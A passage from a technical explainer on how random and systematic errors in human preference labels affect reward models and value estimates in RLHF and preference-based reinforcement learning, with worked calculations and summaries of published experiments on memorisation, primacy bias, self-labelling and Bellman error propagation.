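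The DeBERTa figure fits the formula, but the Gemma figure doesn't quite. Small gaps should shrink to 1 − 2η of their clean size and large ones should shrink further, so with 25% of labels wrong, the average gap should have fallen by at least half. The models saw each pair only once, which may have been too little training for the clean Gemma model's scores to spread out fully, and this could explain the mismatch.

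This damage barely shows up in accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. A team that checks only how often its reward model agrees with people would probably miss the damage. With 10% swapped, the model also ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, though two clean models would presumably disagree on some pairs too.

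Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same pattern on four public datasets, with models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. The models mostly became less certain rather than reversing their rankings. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

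This percentage overstates how well the models held up, because guessing already scores 50%. If a clean model were right 70% of the time, keeping 79% of that accuracy would leave it at about 55%. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, and that model may have done little better than chance. A chat-tuned version of the same model kept 93%, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

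Random error may also make a reward model more biased. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and DeBERTa's score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Presumably, the model relies more on easy cues like length as the evidence about quality gets weaker. The formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each pair separately.

More labels seem to compensate for random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise made 33.6% of 300,000 fixed labels differ from their noiseless versions. The reward models still improved along the same curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

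Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, provide a useful test in control tasks, because they changed both the number of labels and the error rate. By the rule of thumb, twice as many labels with 30% errors should be worth 89% as much as the original number with 20% errors. The results are roughly in line with this:

| Task | Original number of labels, 20% wrong | Twice as many, 30% wrong |
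|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 806 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 400 | 301 |
| Button press (success rate) | 92% | 80% |

Doubling the labels at a 30% error rate raised Walker's return from 493 to 741, which suggests that much of the harm from random error comes from having too few labels. These returns are averages of only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. RIME also filters out labels it classifies as wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

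### Later labels have to outvote a systematic error

Extra labels reduce systematic error only if they favour the opposite answer. Suppose B is really better than A, but 90% of the first 200 labels favour A, perhaps because the person hadn't noticed a fault in A. After the person notices it, 80% of later labels favour B.

The early labels give A 180 votes and B 20, a lead of 160. Each later label gains B 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a vote on average. B therefore needs more than 160 / 0.6 ≈ 266.7 later labels to draw ahead, or 267 in whole labels. In general, if a share a of the early labels favours the wrong item and a share b of the later ones favours the right item, the number of later labels must exceed

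n₁ · (2a − 1) / (2b − 1)

The result depends heavily on what share of the later labels favour B. If only 60% do, it takes more than 800 later labels to overturn the early 200. At 55%, it takes more than 1,600.

Drawing level isn't the same as recovering, as the learned gap shows. Positive numbers mean that B scores higher:

| Later labels | Share of all labels favouring B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
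| 0 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 100 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 267 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 500 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 74% | 1.03 |

The later labels alone would give a gap of 1.39. After 1,000 later labels, five times the number of early ones, the reward model has learned only a little over half of that gap. Until the 267th later label, the agent gets more reward for A than for B, even though the person mostly chooses B.

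In the random-error example, the buffer always favoured the better item, even with 40% of labels wrong. Here, 90% of the early labels for this comparison are wrong, well above the 50% at which the order reverses. The error rate for the whole buffer could hide this, because 180 wrong labels in a buffer of 2,000 are only 9% if the rest are correct.

Wu also tested something close to systematic error by swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest, rather than on random pairs. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it for both models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as the 44% after half of all labels were swapped at random.

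This is relevant to early training, when clips tend to look alike. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a person unsure about close pairs would still get at least half of them right. The test therefore measures the harm from consistent errors on close pairs, and probably overstates the harm from ordinary uncertainty.

### Why a network memorises wrong labels

The calculations above assume that the reward model learns only general rules. A large network can also learn exceptions for particular pairs, and wrong labels make this more likely.

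A label pulls on the score gap with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave it. For example, suppose 20 of 100 labels on similar, clear-cut pairs are wrong. At the start, the model gives every option 50%. The right labels pull with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the model moves towards the correct rule. When it gives the better option 80%, the right labels pull with 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.8 = 16, so they balance at the gap of 1.39 that the formula gives.

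A model that can't tell the pairs apart stops there, but a network that can use incidental details, such as the exact position of a robot's leg in one clip, can reduce its loss further. It does this by making an exception for each wrong label, which lets it give the remaining pairs more than 80%. This is memorisation, because the network reproduces each wrong label without learning anything that applies to other pairs.

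Researchers first studied this sequence in classifiers outside RLHF. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that both linear and deep models first predict the true labels, even for mislabelled examples, and later memorise the wrong ones. According to *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020), common remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, only slow this memorisation. Cheng and colleagues rely on the same sequence in RIME, which treats a label as suspect if the model still gives it a very low probability.

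*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *CleanRM* (2026) study feedback that marks single responses as good or bad. Both present a theorem that where the error rate is high, wrong labels dominate training and force the model to memorise them. To derive it, they split the expected loss into a part for the true label, weighted by one minus the error rate, and a part for the wrong label, weighted by the error rate.

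The split is correct, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Below a 50% error rate, the prediction that minimises expected loss still favours the true label. To memorise labels, a network must also be able to single out individual examples and be trained enough to do so.

### Small buffers and repeated passes

Control tasks seem to meet both conditions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the buffers held 500 to 4,000 labels for walking and running tasks and 10,000 to 80,000 for robot-arm tasks. Their test with real people used just 100 labels. A PEBBLE-style reward network with three hidden layers of 256 units has over 130,000 weights, so it has at least 30 weights per label in the walking and running tasks. Having more weights than labels makes it easy for a network to memorise the labels, but doesn't prove that it does.

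The networks also train on each label many times. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) trains its reward networks for ten passes per update and collects up to 2,000 labels, 20 at a time. If every update covers the whole buffer, the networks train on the first labels about 1,000 times and on the last ones ten times. *PREDILECT* (2024) uses 200 passes at the start and 50 at each later update. With ten batches of labels, the first batch would get about 650 passes and the last would get 50.

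So old labels get more training than their share of the buffer suggests. In the 15-round example, labels from the first five rounds make up a third of the buffer but 54% of the labels the network sees during training, counting repeats and assuming the same number of passes over the buffer at each update. Counted the same way, 26% of the labels it has seen are wrong, compared with 20% in the buffer. These figures are also derived, and they matter only if the network is still affected by its earlier passes, which it might be when each update starts from the previous weights.

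### How much do reward models actually memorise?

The most direct measurement comes from *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which swapped 25% of the training labels in a dataset of summary comparisons. After training, the reward models agreed with about 90% of the untouched training labels, 45% to 49% of the swapped ones, and about 77% of the labels in a validation set.

A model that had memorised nothing would agree with about 23% of the swapped labels, since it would get 77% of those pairs right. Assuming each swapped label is either memorised or judged by the general rule, the models had memorised roughly 30% of them. This estimate is rough, but it puts memorisation somewhere between negligible and complete. The ten HH-RLHF reward models that Wang and colleagues trained also can't have memorised everything, since they still contradicted about a quarter of their own training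 labels.

Reward models seem to vary in how much data repetition they can handle. The report on *Command A* (2025), a language model from Cohere, describes "high memorisation" in its reward models and a collapse in performance on a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore trained on about 4 million lower-quality examples once, and then on about 350,000 better ones.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), by contrast, a reward model trained for five passes with half its labels replaced by arbitrary ones still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test. With clean labels, the score was 84.3%. If there were only two options, about half of the arbitrary labels would be right by chance, so the real error rate was probably nearer 25%. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because they used different data and training settings, and Cohere's account doesn't separate wrong labels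 from correct ones.

Memorising a wrong label isn't always the worst outcome. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two preference datasets and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. The models learned general rules such as "longer is better" and "complying is better than refusing", and memorised pairs that broke those rules. They also relied heavily on memorisation for pairs where people had a strong preference, which a good model should be able to get right without having seen them.

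Verhoeven and colleagues added no wrong labels, so applying their results to label errors is an inference. A network may learn a random error that breaks a general rule as an isolated exception, with limited effect on other pairs. A systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, is itself a general rule, so a network that learns general rules first will learn it early and apply it to new behaviour. Stopping training before the network memorises individual labels would then not prevent this.

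All of these measurements come from language models, whose reward models start with extensive knowledge of text. PEBBLE's small networks start from random weights and learn from far fewer labels, so the results may not apply to them. In RIME's test with real people, five students without robotics training gave 100 labels on a one-legged robot's backflip, and nearly 40% contradicted a reward function written by experts. If those disagreements were random errors, the 100 labels would be worth about four clean ones. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from them, so the disagreements were probably not all random.

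## Why might later feedback fail to correct an early mistake?

Later labels can outweigh earlier wrong ones only if they concern the same behaviour and the reward model learns from both equally well. Four things could prevent this. The agent may stop showing the behaviour that people misjudged. A network that keeps its weights between rounds trains on old labels more often than on new ones. Its early training may also make it worse at learning from new data. Some methods also add labels generated by the reward model, which include its mistakes.

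### The agent avoids behaviour with a low score

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B each round, and a person rates the chosen action from 0 to 1. The reward model scores each action by averaging that action's ratings so far, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. A already has its correct score of 0.5. In the first round the agent tries B, and the person's rating is off by 0.5. Every later rating is accurate.

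| After round | B's score if overrated (true value 0.3) | Next action | B's score if underrated (true value 0.7) | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | B | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.55 | B | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.47 | A | 0.20 | A |
| 10 | 0.47 | A | 0.20 | A |

If the person overrates B, the agent repeats it, and the person corrects the score after two poor rounds. If the person underrates B, they never get another chance to rate it, so the agent loses 0.2 in every round from then on.

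This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it can occur even when the learner doesn't completely avoid an option after bad results. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if negative, only one more. In expectation, a first average of 1 shrinks to about 0.17, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Overall, the expected final average is −0.14 instead of 0. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) reports the same kind of bias for four standard algorithms that choose among several options, three of which explore deliberately.

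Comparisons make matters worse, because a comparison of A with A says nothing about B. Even an overrated action goes uncorrected if the agent does nothing else. If the agent takes B with probability q, and the program draws both clips at random from its current behaviour, the share of pairs that show one of each is 2q(1 − q). In the previous section's example of a systematic error, B needed 267 later labels on the same pair to draw level with A. The total number of comparisons needed to get those 267 depends on how often the agent still takes B:

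| Agent takes B | Pairs that compare A with B | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 534 |
| 10% of the time | 18% | about 1,480 |
| 1% of the time | 2% | about 13,500 |

The second figure is more than the Walker run's whole budget of 1,400. PEBBLE favours 50–50 pairs, which could raise these numbers further, because it would tend to pass over B if the reward model were confidently wrong about it. But PEBBLE draws its clips from stored experience, so behaviour that the agent has only recently abandoned can still come up.

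### A good response may never appear at all

Language models can have this problem without any wrong labels. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, analyse a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own latest responses. They consider a case with only two possible responses, where the starting model gives the better one a very small probability. The training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. They prove that for up to

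½ · exp(1 / (8β))

rounds, there is a fixed chance that every model trained so far falls short of the best one by a set amount. With β at 0.02 this is about 260 rounds, and with β at 0.01 it is about 134,000. A weak penalty allows the ideal model to favour a response that the starting model almost never writes, but it doesn't help the training find that response. This is a worst case, since the proof picks a starting model on which the method does badly.

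### Exploration helps if the reward model is unsure

When only a few ratings are wrong, a little exploration can be enough to correct the mistake. In the rating example, B needs only two additional accurate ratings to overtake A. An agent that tries B in a random 10% of rounds would get them after 20 rounds on average, while an agent that tries B in 1% of rounds would need 200.

Exploring where the reward model is unsure is more efficient. The method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the agent extra reward for behaviour on which several reward networks disagree, and the agent learned control tasks with less feedback than it needed with other exploration methods. Xie and colleagues train language models with a bonus that has a similar purpose, and in a preliminary test their method needed much less preference data than methods without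 the bonus. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that such bonuses make the model overestimate uncertain rewards. In terms of the table above, the bonuses replace a lasting error with one that tends to correct itself.

But an uncertainty bonus may not help with a wrong label that the reward model has learned well. PEBBLE's three reward networks all train on the same preference buffer. If they all learn the same mistake, their predictions match and the agent gets no bonus for trying B again.

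Real agents probably don't get stuck as badly as the one in the table. Denrell notes that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. PEBBLE trains its agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards them for varying their actions, so they are less likely to abandon an action completely. A reward network also generalises, unlike separate averages, so B's score can rise without anyone seeing B again if people judge behaviour that resembles it. How often this corrects an underrated behaviour's score is unknown, because none of these papers follows a wrongly rejected behaviour through the later rounds of preference training.

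### Old labels get more training

A reward model that makes repeated passes over a growing buffer trains more on old labels than on new ones. With ten equal rounds and a fixed number of passes per round, a PEBBLE reward network trains on each first-round label ten times as often as on each last-round label.

The imbalance is greater if each round has a fixed number of gradient steps, because the same amount of training then has to cover a growing buffer. Suppose each round adds n labels and each update draws S labels at random. In round t the buffer holds t·n labels, so the network sees each of them S/(t·n) times on average. Over ten rounds, it sees a first-round label

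(S/n) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 2.93 · S/n

times, and a last-round label 0.1 · S/n times. The ratio is about 29.

| Round in which the label arrived | Uses relative to a last-round label, fixed passes | Uses relative to a last-round label, fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

First-round labels make up 10% of the final buffer, but they account for 18% of all training if each round makes the same number of passes over the buffer, and 29% if each round takes the same number of gradient steps. Lee and colleagues describe PEBBLE's reward update in gradient steps, so the 29% figure applies to PEBBLE if the number of steps stays the same each round.

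Random error in labels averages out only if all labels have similar influence. Similarly, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that noise in an agent's experience should cancel out if training weights every sample equally, regardless of when the agent collected it.

However, using a label 29 times as often doesn't necessarily give it 29 times as much influence. A correct early label has little further effect once the network predicts it well. By the end of a round, the loss also counts every label in the buffer once, whatever its age. If that loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, the final model depends only on what is in the buffer. Logistic regression has such a loss, and so does a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, since it is a form of logistic regression.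 A neural network's loss has many low points, so early training can affect which one the network ends up in.

The extra passes matter more for wrong labels, because they give the network more chances to memorise them.

### Early training can leave a network worse at learning

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested whether a network's starting point matters when data arrives in stages. They trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers that trained on all of it from new random weights. Both kinds fitted the training data equally well, but the ones that continued from earlier weights did worse on new images. These are their results with Adam, the optimiser that PEBBLE also uses for its reward networks:

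| Model | Photos of objects (CIFAR-10): fresh start | Continued | House numbers (SVHN): fresh start | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer image network | 78.0% | 74.4% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

Logistic regression lost very little, as expected for a model whose loss has a single lowest point. The three-layer network, the closest of these models to a PEBBLE reward network, lost 3 to 7 percentage points, but only 1 to 2 with a simpler optimiser.

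In another test, Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time and trained the 18-layer network to convergence after each batch. The gap between continuing and restarting grew as more data arrived. Even a few passes over the first half of the data did some damage. Some training settings closed the gap, but only by largely overwriting the network's earlier weights, and training then took about as long as starting again.

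The experiment used ordinary data, and the first half was as good as the second. It therefore shows that a network can learn less well from the full dataset after training on part of it, but not the stronger claim that the network retains particular early mistakes.

### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

Work on reinforcement learning agents gives the stronger claim some support. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents tend to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In the most extreme test, the researchers collected 100 steps of experience from a simulated four-legged robot and updated the agent on them 100,000 times. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps of normal training.

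They also took an agent that had failed because it trained too often on each piece of experience, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, which suggests that the failed agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the agent's networks while keeping the replay buffer. Resetting all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps raised its typical score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

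Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) present the main challenge to this explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the first test on a simpler task, with 1,000 steps of experience and up to 100,000 updates. The agents' value estimates grew far too large, even for actions in the training data. If the agents had merely overfitted that data, their estimates for it should have been accurate. Most of the agents eventually learned, but undoing the inflated estimates took a long time. Changing the network to keep its internal features small prevented the problem, and agents with this change started learning immediately.

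This explanation wouldn't apply to reward models. A Q-function learns partly from its own predictions of future value, so one overestimate can lead to more, whereas a reward model learns from fixed labels. PEBBLE also limits each reward network's output to between −1 and 1, so its scores can't keep growing.

Bordne and Biedenkapp's results support both explanations. They added random noise to what SAC agents observed in three walking and running tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the advantage of resetting the networks grew with the noise, as we would expect if agents overfit noisy early data. But Bordne and Biedenkapp didn't verify this directly, and in the worst failure the value estimates diverged, as Hussing and colleagues would predict. The noise was also in the observations, whereas wrong preference labels would add noise to the rewards.

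Some agents use a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. It is a closer analogue to a reward model, which also learns from a growing store of recorded data. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) found in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* that resetting the world model improved performance, while resetting the agent made it worse. Early data can therefore do lasting damage to a network that only makes predictions, so the same problem is more plausible in reward models.

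### Do reward models suffer from this?

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It compares several ways of training a 9-billion-parameter language model on simulated human choices. The "periodic" method restarts the reward model after every 25,600 choices and trains it on all the choices collected so far. The "online" method never restarts the reward model and adjusts it after each batch of 64 choices. The best method is a version of the online one that also tracks uncertainty and uses it to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000.

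So continuing from earlier weights can work well. But the online method also collects fresher responses than the periodic one, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the starting weights. The online method updates the reward model on each batch as it arrives instead of going over the whole buffer every round, so it also avoids training on old labels more times than new ones.

A reward model can also have the opposite problem and forget what it learned before. *FLoRA* (2025), which adapts a robot's reward model to a new person's preferences, warns that this can happen when the model is trained too closely on a narrow set of new labels. It avoids this by keeping the original reward model and changing only a small number of parameters. Whether a network stays fitted to old labels or forgets them presumably depends on how much it trains on old labels and how much on new ones. PEBBLE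 keeps all the old labels in its training data, so its reward model is less likely to forget them.

### When the reward model labels its own data

Human labels are expensive, so some methods have the reward model label more pairs. The model scores unlabelled pairs, keeps those it is confident about, and trains on its own labels. SURF does this in control tasks, and it performs poorly when some of the human labels are wrong.

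A reward model can make an early mistake harder to correct by labelling new data itself. Suppose people have compared A with B 100 times, and 70 of the labels wrongly favour A. The reward model learns to give A a 70% chance of winning. If it then labels 400 similar pairs by picking the likelier winner, all 400 labels favour A. The share of labels favouring A rises from 70% to 94%, and the learned gap in reward rises from 0.85 to 2.75. If 80% of later human labels favour B, it would take 734 of them for B to draw level, compared with 67 without the self-labelling.

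The same process can also remove mistakes. If the 70 labels had correctly favoured A and the other 30 were random errors, the 400 new labels would all be right. Self-labelling reinforces the majority label for each kind of behaviour, so it tends to reduce random error and entrench systematic error.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that train on their own most common answers. This training works when the model's errors are rare and specific to single prompts, because they then cancel out. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of the training update. Rewards that favoured one kind of response on every prompt, such as confident answers, did measurably worse. The paper predicts that self-made labels will fail where the model has the same misconception across many prompts, or where repeated training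 on the same prompts lets errors build up.

### Do the errors build up in practice?

Training a model on labels it made itself can reinforce its early mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main reason this kind of training collapses. Replacing a well-chosen subset of them with true labels prevented the collapse, while other ways of choosing the subset did not. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) had a small vision-language model write seven answers to each question and train on the consensus, and its accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the seven answers were too alike, so the training reinforced early mistakes, but it doesn't test this explanation.

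The best evidence that build-up isn't inevitable comes from *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2025). Huang, Fan and colleagues trained reward models on 15% of the human labels in four datasets, then had the models label the rest over several rounds. Accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on average. On HH-RLHF, a model based on Llama 3 8B went from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% it reached with all the human labels. The method keeps the models' own labels from earlier rounds, so errors could have accumulated. Huang and colleagues warn that adding more similar data can eventually harm the model, and they stop when too few pairs pass a confidence test.

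This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover poor early labels. The initial 15% came from the same datasets as the remaining labels, so we have no reason to think they were worse. Accuracy here also means agreement with human labels, so if the labelers tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model that exaggerates this preference may lose little accuracy or even gain some.

Other methods try to make the new labels more reliable. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the reward model's current answer with the average of its answers from earlier rounds. This should reduce random variation, but if the model has been wrong about a pair from the start, the average is wrong too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from a separate reference model, which it updates during training. Without updates, the reference model can't correct its early mistakes. In one test, the labels' accuracy rose steadily with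 updates but stayed around 25% when the researchers stopped them.

### What restarting the reward model fixes

Training a new reward model on the whole buffer each round removes two of these problems. The new network trains on every label equally often, and it has no earlier preference training to overcome. Wolf and colleagues use this method. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) does too, returning the language model to its original weights after each batch of labels and training it on all the preferences so far. Restarting a language model normally means going back to the pretrained weights, which contain no mistakes from the preference buffer.

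The other two problems are in the data, so restarting the reward model doesn't fix them. If the buffer wrongly ranks B below A and the agent no longer takes B, the new reward model learns the same ranking and people still don't see B. Labels made by the old reward model also remain unless the developers delete them and relabel the pairs with the new model, and even then the new model will repeat any systematic error in the human labels. Restarting the reward model also doesn't reset the agent, and a language model that continues from the previous round's weights may not recover from early overoptimisation.

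Restarting should take little compute in control tasks, where the reward networks are small. For language models, Asghari and colleagues warn that frequent restarts require a great deal of compute. As a compromise, Ash and Adams shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise before each round of training. In their image tests, this closed most or all of the gap with a fresh start and took less training time. None of these papers tests this method on a reward model trained on wrong early labels.

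## How does an error in the reward model get into value estimates?

In control tasks, the agent acts on value estimates, which add up the reward model's scores over many future steps. A small error in each score can therefore become a large error in the total. The agent learns these estimates gradually, so they can stay wrong for some time after the reward model has improved.

### The Bellman update

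An agent can't wait for all its future rewards before it learns, so it works out each value from the next one. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and reaches state s', where its policy would choose action a'. The Bellman update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · Q(s', a')

In PEBBLE, r is the reward model's score. The program draws a random batch of experience from the replay buffer, measures the squared difference between each Q-value and its target, and adjusts the Q-function's weights to reduce that difference. SAC's target also includes a bonus for varied actions, but this bonus doesn't depend on the reward model.

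Repeated updates pass rewards back to the value estimates of earlier actions, along with any errors in those rewards. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 too much reward for any action a robot takes in one pose. The first round of updates makes the values of actions in that pose 0.5 too high. The second makes the value of the action that led to the pose 0.495 too high, and the third makes the value of the action before that 0.49 too high. Once the estimates settle, an action that reliably leads to the pose 50 steps later has a value about 0.30 too high, even if the reward model scores that action correctly.

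### How large can the error get?

Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most e for every state and action. Let D be the largest resulting error in the value of any action under a fixed policy. By the Bellman formula, an action's value can be wrong by at most e from its own reward, plus γ times the error in the next value, which is itself at most D. So

D ≤ e + γ · D, which gives D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

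At a discount factor of 0.99, the value error can be up to 100 times the reward error.

This limit applies to the exact values that the learned reward implies. The agent's value network only approximates them. If the network is off by at most a further α, the total error is at most

e / (1 − γ) + α

Error in a value estimate can come from the reward model or from the value network. Better value learning can't reduce the part that comes from the reward model, and the part that comes from the value network can be large even when every reward is correct.

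An agent that finds the best policy under the learned reward may overestimate that policy's value by up to the bound, e / (1 − γ), and underestimate the value of the truly best policy by up to the same amount. The true value of the policy it finds can therefore be at most 2e / (1 − γ) below that of the best policy.

Value errors reach the limit only if the reward is wrong by the full amount, in the same direction, at every step. Even then they may do no harm. At a discount of 0.99, adding 0.05 to every reward raises every value by 5 but doesn't change which action has the highest value, as long as the agent can't make episodes longer or shorter. The harm comes from errors that raise the reward for one kind of behaviour relative to another. If a shuffling gait gets an extra 0.05 per step and a proper walk doesn't, the agent will prefer to shuffle unless the true reward for walking is higher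 by more than 0.05 per step.

### A bound for the behaviour the agent actually shows

The worst-case e isn't very informative, because a reward model is probably badly wrong about some behaviour that nobody has judged. Hu and colleagues therefore use averages in their 2023 paper, which proposes a method called query-policy alignment (QPA). They average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, a distribution they write as d^π. If the average reward error is at most ε, and the value network's average error in approximating the learned reward's exact values is at most α, their bound on the average value error is

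ε / (1 − γ) + α

The proof uses the same recursion, but with an extra assumption. The average error after one step is at most ε plus γ times the average error at the next state and action. Hu and colleagues then treat this second average as another average over d^π, which is valid if another step leaves the distribution of visits unchanged, as it would for a robot that has settled into a steady gait.

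The average bound isn't valid for every definition of d^π. One common definition weights a visit at step t in proportion to γ^t. Suppose the reward is wrong only at step 200, counting from zero. Each of the 201 steps up to that point then contributes equally to the average value error, which comes to 201 times the average reward error, while the formula allows only 100 times. The worst-case bound still holds because a maximum over all states and actions includes the next state and action. Cheng and colleagues prove the same average bound in their RIME paper, under the same assumption about d^π.

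Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuitive explanation for their method, and it is useful for that. But the bound averages error over the agent's own behaviour, so it doesn't limit the error in the values of actions the agent doesn't take. The agent has to compare those actions with the ones it does take to improve its policy. If it avoids an action whose value it underestimates, for example, that error may never enter the average.

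### Persistent error and fresh error

How much a reward error adds to the values depends on whether it repeats. If the reward is too high by 0.05 at every step, the discounted total is too high by 0.05 / (1 − γ). Now suppose the error is a fresh random draw at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only

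0.05 / √(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Constant error of 0.05 | Independent errors, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 1.12 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant error shifts the total 14 times as much as fresh noise does. The difference in the learned value estimates is even larger, because 0.35 is the error from fresh noise in a single run of future rewards, and the value network would average over many runs. With 100 independent runs, that error would be about 0.035.

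Random mistakes in preference labels look like the second kind of error but behave like the first once the reward model has learned them. A mistake is random only when the person gives the label. After training, it is part of the network's weights, so the reward model gives the same score every time the agent repeats the same action in the same state, and averaging over more of the agent's experience can't remove the error. The network also gives similar scores to similar states, so neighbouring steps tend to share an error. The next update of the reward model may not remove the error either, because the wrong label is still in the preference buffer.

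A learned error can do this even if it varies from step to step. Suppose a robot's gait repeats every 20 steps, and the reward model has a separate random error for each of the 20 positions, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors partly cancel within a cycle, but what remains repeats every cycle. At a discount of 0.99, the standard deviation of the value error is about 1.1, three times that for fresh noise.

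Reward errors that are hard to detect from labels can still have a large effect on value estimates. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 over a 50-step segment, which changes a predicted preference from 50% to 62%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 70 labels on that kind of pair. If the error persists, it adds 1 to the value estimate, which equals the maximum reward PEBBLE's reward network can give for a single step.

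### Old scores in the replay buffer

When the reward model changes, the rewards stored in the replay buffer go out of date. In the Walker run, the tenth and last feedback round comes after about 190,000 steps. If the program kept all experience and never updated the stored rewards, 20,000 steps later only about 10% of the buffer would have rewards from the latest reward model. Another 5% would still have novelty rewards from the exploration phase. The value network would learn from a mixture of rewards from ten reward models and a novelty bonus.

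One solution is to use only fresh experience. Lee and colleagues explain that Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, but that discarding past experience slows learning and so requires more human feedback. PEBBLE builds on that work but keeps past experience and relabels it after every update of the reward model.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per variant. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase sped up learning and improved the final result. They show these gains as learning curves for this one task. The test shows that out-of-date rewards do harm, but because the scripted teacher made no mistakes, it doesn't show how well relabelling works when many labels are wrong.

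Relabelling is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains an agent from a language model's preferences and relabels the entire replay buffer whenever the reward model changes. The agent collects its first experience while training on an arbitrary stand-in reward, so without relabelling some stored rewards would be meaningless.

However, the stored rewards can only be as good as the latest reward model. If a batch of wrong labels makes the reward model worse, relabelling spreads the new errors to all past experience, including steps that previously had accurate rewards.

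### The value network has to relearn

Relabelling doesn't change the value network, which still contains what it learned from the old rewards. Suppose the old reward was 0.05 too high at every step, so the values are 5 too high, and the new reward is exactly right. The next target for each value is

correct reward + 0.99 × (correct next value + 5)

which is still 4.95 too high. Each full sweep of updates over all states and actions removes just 1% of the remaining error. After 100 sweeps the values are 1.8 too high, and it takes about 229 sweeps to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size. In general, a tenfold reduction takes ln(10) / −ln(γ) sweeps, which is 22 at a discount of 0.9 and about 2,300 at 0.99's longer-sighted neighbour, 0.999.

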